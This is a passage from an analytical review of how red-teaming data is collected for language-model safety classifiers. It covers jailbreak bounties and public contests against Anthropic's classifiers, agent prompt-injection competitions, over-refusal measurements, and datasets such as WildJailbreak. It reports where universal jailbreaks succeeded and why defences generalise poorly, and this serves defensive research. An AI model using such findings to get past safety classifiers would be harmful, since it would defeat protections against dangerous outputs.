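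The participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nine contained such answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five.

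One report had seemed to show a complete success, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. The system did fail, though not because of anything the classifier had learned.

The system resisted attacks well, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that refuses that many requests will stop many attacks even if it detects harmful intent poorly.

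Sharma and colleagues also used a random tenth of the participants' prompts as a fixed test. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against the ordinary safety-trained assistant. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded, so the classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The results of the live test were more mixed, since the same people, with thousands of hours to adapt, had produced nine reports that answered most of the questions.

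A less strict version did even better on the same prompts and refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. But nobody had attacked that version directly, so its score measures only how it handled attacks aimed at the stricter version.

#### The public demonstration

Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by such classifiers. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system.

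Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them (a team of two) with a universal jailbreak. The participants had some help that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so any weakness found early was still there at the end.

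#### The 2026 systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of classifiers in live tests with eight forbidden questions and maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a high-risk failure whenever a single attack drew answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
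|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check on prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then a fuller one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version, and its one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The final version refused only one ordinary request in 2,000, so excessive caution doesn't explain its strength, though it might explain the first prototype's.

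The final version's one failure in 198,000 attempts is not enough evidence that it is better than the versions before it. At the first system's failure rate, we would expect about 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. However, Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between versions.

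No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on which outsiders a developer recruits, since people who answer a call for attackers are also a pool with its own limits. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention outside experts finding a universal jailbreak for the final version, but that is reassuring only if equally capable experts attacked it.

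They also ran a fixed test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had never entered the training data. Tests on attack prompts generally don't separate writers this way. The best probe on the assistant's internal activity let through about 1.4% of these attacks at a threshold where it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary users' prompts. Combining the probe with a separate classifier further reduced the share of attacks that got through.

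This is good evidence that protection can extend to new writers, at least for a narrow subject. But Cunningham and colleagues compared many designs on the same attacks, which inflates the best score a little. They also give no comparable score for writers whose attacks were in the training data, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers do better against those writers. Anthropic excluded some red-teamers, which suggests that it had trained on the attacks of others. If so, it could make that comparison with data it already has.

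### What public competitions add

Competitions attract many more people than a bounty programme usually does. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their developers' rules while acting as agents. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed on every kind of violation in the contest.

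*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants and 13 models, including members of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 families. Both companies have since released newer models. About 3.2% of the contest's 271,588 chats led to a successful attack. The two contests used different tasks, so their similar rates don't show that models had stopped improving. Both contests show that a model can resist nearly every attempt and still fail many times in a large live test.

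The attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on models that had not taken part. If a model's weaknesses came mainly from the habits of the particular people its developer had hired, different developers' models should tend to have different weaknesses. Attacks that work on several developers' models therefore suggest that the weaknesses are more general. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may hire through the same data companies and train on the same public datasets.

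#### Do a few people account for most of the successes?

Fewer people seem to get through when the defences are better. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 tasks. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. In Anthropic's demonstration, about 1% of participants passed all eight questions.

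This makes it hard to interpret a test in which a small group of outsiders finds no universal jailbreak. Suppose one participant in 339 can find one, as in the demonstration. A random group of 20 would then have a 94% chance of including nobody who can. For a group of 183, the number of active participants in Anthropic's first bounty, the chance is still 58%. The two events used different systems, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

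Successful strategies can also be concentrated in a few types. Sharma and colleagues found that two approaches dominated the most serious reports, and both worked partly by exploiting how Anthropic graded answers. In the public demonstration, Anthropic sorted the most successful strategies into four broad groups. A large number of attacks can therefore include a lot of repetition. The 2026 contest removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, but it would have counted a copy with one changed word as new.

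Outsiders therefore have habits too. A developer who retrained a model on the successful attacks from a public contest could end up with data from a handful of skilled people, much as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers in 2022. This data would fill some gaps, but the developer would need another group of people to test whether the model had learned to resist more than the contestants' favourite approaches.

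### A live test that would isolate writer habits

Redwood had contractors attack classifiers trained with and without examples like theirs. It assigned the classifiers at random each day and didn't tell the contractors which one they had. This was half of the right design, but the experiment also needed a group of attackers from outside the pool.

A full experiment would use two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the insiders' attacks. Insiders and outsiders would attack both models, with the same list of harms, the same number of hours, and the same tools and feedback. Suppose the average time for each successful attack is as follows (the numbers are invented):

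| Model | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the insiders' attacks | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Trained with the insiders' attacks | 6 hours | 3 hours |

The insiders' data made the model three times as hard for insiders to beat but only one and a half times as hard for outsiders. The protection specific to insiders is the ratio of the two:

(6 / 2) / (3 / 2) = 2

If the model had learned only general robustness, outsiders would also need 6 hours and the ratio would be 1. If it had learned only the insiders' habits, outsiders would still need 2 hours and the ratio would be 3. Comparing each group's time on one model with its own time on the other would reduce the effect of skill differences between the groups.

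Both models must refuse the same share of harmless requests, or the stricter one will look more robust than it is. The researcher should also analyze each person's first few attempts separately. An insider whose usual phrase stops working will soon try something else, so the average over a long session could hide a strong effect of habit.

A third group of attackers would help separate personal habits from the collection setup. They would be new hires from the same marketplace as the insiders, working from the instructions the insiders had when they wrote the training data. If the training protected the model almost as well against the new hires as against the insiders, but not against other outsiders, the model would have learned patterns that the whole pool shares. If it protected mainly against the insiders themselves, personal habits would be the better explanation.

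The experiment would need a lot of attacking time. If the comparison within each group were as precise as Redwood's test without the editing software, a measured ratio of 2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6, which barely excludes 1, the ratio that means no effect. Detecting a ratio of 1.3 with the same confidence would take about seven times as much data.

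## Do machine-written or differently collected attacks avoid the problem?

Replacing the crowd with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because models also have writing habits and people still choose what the models write about. The most promising remedy for both human and machine writers is to pair attacks with harmless prompts in the same style and wording, so that neither style nor wording predicts the label. A model can produce thousands of these pairs, which may be its biggest advantage over a crowd.

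### How models write attacks

Some developers give a model examples to imitate, as the creators of AdvBench did with their 50 handwritten requests. Others give it a list of tactics to apply to plain harmful requests, or write rules about what to allow and what to block, as Sharma and colleagues did for Anthropic's classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a dataset built from rules. The developers divided 46 policies into 2,940 narrow subjects and used models to write and translate about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful.

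A developer can also use rewards to train the attacking model. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had one model propose goals, then rewarded the attacking model for prompts that achieved a goal and differed from its earlier attempts.

People still choose the examples, tactics and rules, and they decide what counts as a different attack. If they overlook a kind of harm, even a very large set of prompts may not include it.

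The generating model's safeguards can narrow the data further. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, asked a GPT-5 model for 200 prompts about self-harm, but the model's content filter let only 14 through. It then used a program that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts, much like the template-filling of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

### Models have recognisable habits

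In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chatbots to the same set of prompts. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model reworded or translated the replies.

Making a model's word choices more random does little to hide which model wrote the text. The classifier could identify which of five levels of randomness had produced a model's reply only 38% of the time, so the replies must have been similar at every level. It could identify which of four sizes of the same model had written a reply only 60% of the time. A developer who wants the equivalent of several writers would therefore probably do better to use models from different companies. Sun and colleagues also warn that a model trained on another model's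 text can inherit many of its habits.

They studied replies, not attack prompts, which may be harder to attribute because many are short. But a dataset from one generator resembles a dataset from one very prolific writer. If the generator writes only the attacks, its style reveals the label.

An early version of HaloGuard had a similar problem. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was harmful. They fixed this by translating harmless prompts too. They also based the generated prompts on real ones, because machine-written prompts tend to be unusually tidy and explicit.

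Using models to label the data can add another shortcut. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), superficial features of the text, such as an apology, changed the verdicts of every model tested as a judge of safety. A classifier trained on such verdicts could learn the judge's biases along with the generator's style.

### Are machine-written attacks more varied?

Whether people or machines write more varied attacks depends on the particular people and machines being compared. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in several collections of prompts, then grouped similar tactics.

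| Who wrote the prompts | Prompts | Different tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a public chatbot (WildChat) | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.9 |
| People who shared attacks online (DAN) | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| An automated attack method (PAIR) | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's red-teamers | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The people who shared attacks online used a much wider range of tactics than the automated method, which used a wider range than Anthropic's paid writers. This suggests that motivation matters more than whether the writer is human. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the paid writers. They attacked weaker models, which may have needed less elaborate tactics, and the chatbot users' prompts counted only if they got past a model with some safety training.

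Automated methods also differ in how varied their attacks are. *OpenRT* (2026) scored many of them on variety, and the scores ranged from almost zero to 0.82. Methods built on fixed templates scored lowest. Less varied attacks weren't always less successful, since one method with a variety score of only 0.17 succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2.

Automatic scores can also overstate variety. In *Active Attacks*, some prompts were far apart by a standard distance measure but concentrated in a few categories of harm.

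Giving a machine tactics from many people seems to help it find more varied attacks. Jiang and colleagues had a model combine tactics they had collected from chatbot users. The combined tactics broke GPT-4 on 80% of requests, about the same as PAIR's 79%. But when each method had 30 attempts to find up to five different successful attacks on the same request, the average success rate was 60% for the combined tactics and 45% for PAIR.

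Variety may also affect how good the resulting classifier is. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) produced unsafe replies by altering a model's internal activity. The harder they pushed the model towards unsafe replies, the less varied the replies became. Only 41 of their 136 settings produced a better classifier than prompting the model did. A score that included variety predicted the classifier's quality more consistently than one that covered only harmfulness and coherence.

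### Machine copies of human attacks

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) tested whether a machine could make human attacks more useful by writing similar ones. Max Bartolo, who had led the earlier reading-comprehension study, and his colleagues trained a language model on the 30,000 adversarial questions from that study and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions.

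A program picked possible answers from Wikipedia passages, and a language model wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then answered each question. The researchers kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer, replaced the intended answer if at least two agreed on a different one, and discarded the rest.

They trained RoBERTa on the machine-written questions, then on the human-written ones. For a live test, they randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four versions of RoBERTa. Workers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents whenever the model failed on a valid one. The middle column shows scores on questions that people wrote to fool RoBERTa in the earlier study.

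| Training data | Score on earlier attacks | Live questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human attacks | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same plus 315,000 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same plus another 1.5 million from new passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The human attacks doubled RoBERTa's score on similar attacks but made the model only slightly harder for live attackers to fool. The first set of machine-written questions added only five points to that score but halved the share of live questions that fooled the model. It also improved performance on 9 of 12 other question-answering datasets.

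The exact size of the live improvement is uncertain. The last two models scored almost the same on the earlier attacks, yet people fooled one noticeably more often than the other, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The live attackers also came from the same marketplace as the original writers, and some may have taken part in both studies.

The machine-written questions still had human habits, because their generator was trained on questions from crowdworkers. They also couldn't fully replace the human-written ones. A model trained only on the best machine-written questions scored 2 to 8 points lower on the three adversarial tests than one trained on human data, and the gap was largest on the questions that people had written against the strongest model.

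### WildJailbreak and its harmless look-alikes

Jiang and colleagues used their collection of tactics to build WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. The tactics came from about 16,850 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, and GPT-4 found the other tactics. GPT-4 also wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resemble them. A model then used the tactics to disguise both kinds, so the dataset includes 78,706 prompts that look like attacks but contain no harmful request.

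To measure the effect of each part, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions and different parts of the dataset. Lower is better in every column.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised attacks from WildJailbreak that succeeded | Attacks shared online that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
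| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All harmful, no harmless | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model blocked nearly every disguised attack from WildJailbreak but also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. It had apparently learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples almost eliminated those refusals, and the model let through only slightly more attacks.

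The harmless prompts also seem to have improved protection against attacks from other sources. The success rate of attacks that people had shared online fell from 36.7% to 14.0%. The model could have stopped relying on the generator's disguises and relied more on the request itself, but the larger size of the full dataset could also explain the drop.

A mixture of older public datasets did worse, with attacks succeeding 27.3% of the time, even though it included examples from the same online collection. So machine-written data can protect against human attacks at least as well as some human data. However, the tactics in WildJailbreak originally came from people.

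The reduction in over-refusal may not extend to other kinds of prompt, because the look-alikes in the test came from the same generator as those in the training data. On XSTest's 250 handwritten harmless prompts, refusals fell only from 10.0% to 8.8%, which could easily be chance. Those prompts aren't disguised, so the model may have had less over-refusal to unlearn. Developers still use WildJailbreak's look-alikes for this purpose, as in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model initially refused 17.5% of the time.

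### Changing how people write attacks

A developer who keeps using human writers can change whom to hire, what to ask for and how many examples to accept from each person. Most of these changes can weaken a shortcut in the training data. Setting aside some writers' examples for testing reveals a shortcut but doesn't weaken it.

#### A cap on each writer

A cap on attacks per writer limits how often any one person's habits appear. In the stock-phrase example, the developer could keep only some of the prolific writer's 300 attacks and replace the others with attacks by new people, who rarely use the phrase.

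| Limit for the prolific writer | Attacks with the phrase | Harmless prompts with the phrase | Share that are attacks | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 247 | 10 | 96% | 15 |
| 50 attacks | about 50 | 10 | 83% | 5 |
| 10 attacks | about 18 | 10 | 64% | 1.5 |

Capping each writer at 50 attacks leaves a strong clue, while a cap of 10 makes the clue hard to distinguish from chance. Even a cap of 50 would have left Anthropic with at most about 10,000 of its 38,961 attacks, and collecting the full number would have required at least 780 writers. A cap, like hiring more writers, doesn't remove habits copied from the instructions.

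Nobody seems to have measured the effect of capping each person's contributions alone. The hate-speech researchers who limited the number of tweets per user also added tweets from other datasets. Bartolo's team allowed each person at most 50 questions in their live test and gave every person's error rate equal weight. These steps kept a few busy workers from dominating the result but didn't change the training data.

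#### Recruitment and assigned topics

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to control both who attacked a model and what they attacked. At Google DeepMind, they collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red-teamers, an average of 37 each. A program gave each person a randomly chosen rule that they had to get the model to break, along with a type of use to imitate and a level of aggressiveness. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a group to target. Red-teamers chose the specific topic themselves.

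Random assignment stops people from returning to the same kind of harm every time, so it should weaken the link between a writer and a subject, but it doesn't change anyone's style. Everyone also works from the same instruction template, which could create new shared patterns, as Feffer and colleagues' experiment with instructions suggests.

Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several projects into 20 groups by topic. The three largest groups contained 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of those from a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, so STAR didn't spread its attacks more evenly across topics. But its largest groups were gender bias, racism and medicine, all subjects its instructions had asked for. Assigning topics therefore helps developers collect attacks on subjects they already know they lack, but doesn't help them discover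 which other subjects are missing.

Recruiting by background affected the ratings more clearly than the attacks. Weidinger and colleagues did not find that members of a targeted group were more successful than other people at attacking the model on the subject of that group. But group members judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of the conversations they rated, compared with 41% for raters outside the group. The study didn't test whether the two groups wrote different kinds of attack, and it didn't train a model on the data, so the effect of this recruiting on robustness is unknown.

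#### Minimal edits

Minimal edits, like the label-reversing ones in Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project, can remove shortcuts from the training data, including ones nobody has noticed.

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. Training on human edits lowered a detector's score on tests from its own dataset but raised it on nearly all the outside datasets. ChatGPT's edits were a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

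ChatGPT's main weakness was that its edits often failed to change the label. When two of the researchers checked samples of 100, 14% of its supposedly harmless edits of sexist texts were still sexist, and 42% of its hate-speech edits had kept their original label. The earlier projects had checked their human edits, but Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked, so the comparison partly measures the value of checking. Current models would presumably do better.

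ChatGPT also made larger changes, averaging 12 to 15 words or word fragments per text, compared with 2 to 7 for people. If people write the attacks and a model rewrites them as harmless prompts, the model's style could become a sign that a prompt is harmless. Having the same model rewrite both versions would avoid this.

Newer work on refusals points to the same conclusion. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) added pairs of prompts to the training data that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. Wrong refusals fell sharply, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) searched its harmful training data for phrases that triggered refusals and wrote harmless prompts around them. Training on these prompts led to far fewer wrong refusals than training on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, even with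 fewer examples.

HaloGuard applies the idea on a larger scale, pairing every harmful subject with a harmless counterpart. Its smaller model averaged 90.9 on seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best competitor. But the developers don't report results for a version without the pairs, so the pairs may not explain the lead. Real prompts from the training portions of four of those benchmarks also helped shape HaloGuard's data, which probably made the tests more familiar to the model.

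#### Harmless prompts from the same writers

Having red-teamers also write harmless prompts takes less careful work than editing each attack, but it controls for fewer differences between the two kinds of prompt. If someone writes attacks about weapons and harmless prompts about cooking, a model can still use the topic to tell them apart. A developer could fix this by assigning each writer a topic, as in STAR, and then choosing at random whether the prompt should be harmful.

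No published experiment appears to have measured this for human red-teamers. WildJailbreak is the closest machine equivalent, since the same models wrote its harmful and harmless prompts with the same tactics. Its results suggest the change is worth trying, but they can't show how much of a person's style a classifier would otherwise learn.

#### Separate test writers

Adversarial NLI included some writers' examples only in the test data. Machine-written data need the same kind of test, with some generators' prompts used only for testing. HaloGuard's developers kept each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their variants and translations together in either the training or the test data. This prevents near-copies from inflating the score, but the same generators wrote both sets. In *Active Attacks*, models trained on prompts from the two weakest generators blocked only about half of the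 attacks by other methods. That result doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar style from that of poor training data, because those generators had found few effective attacks.
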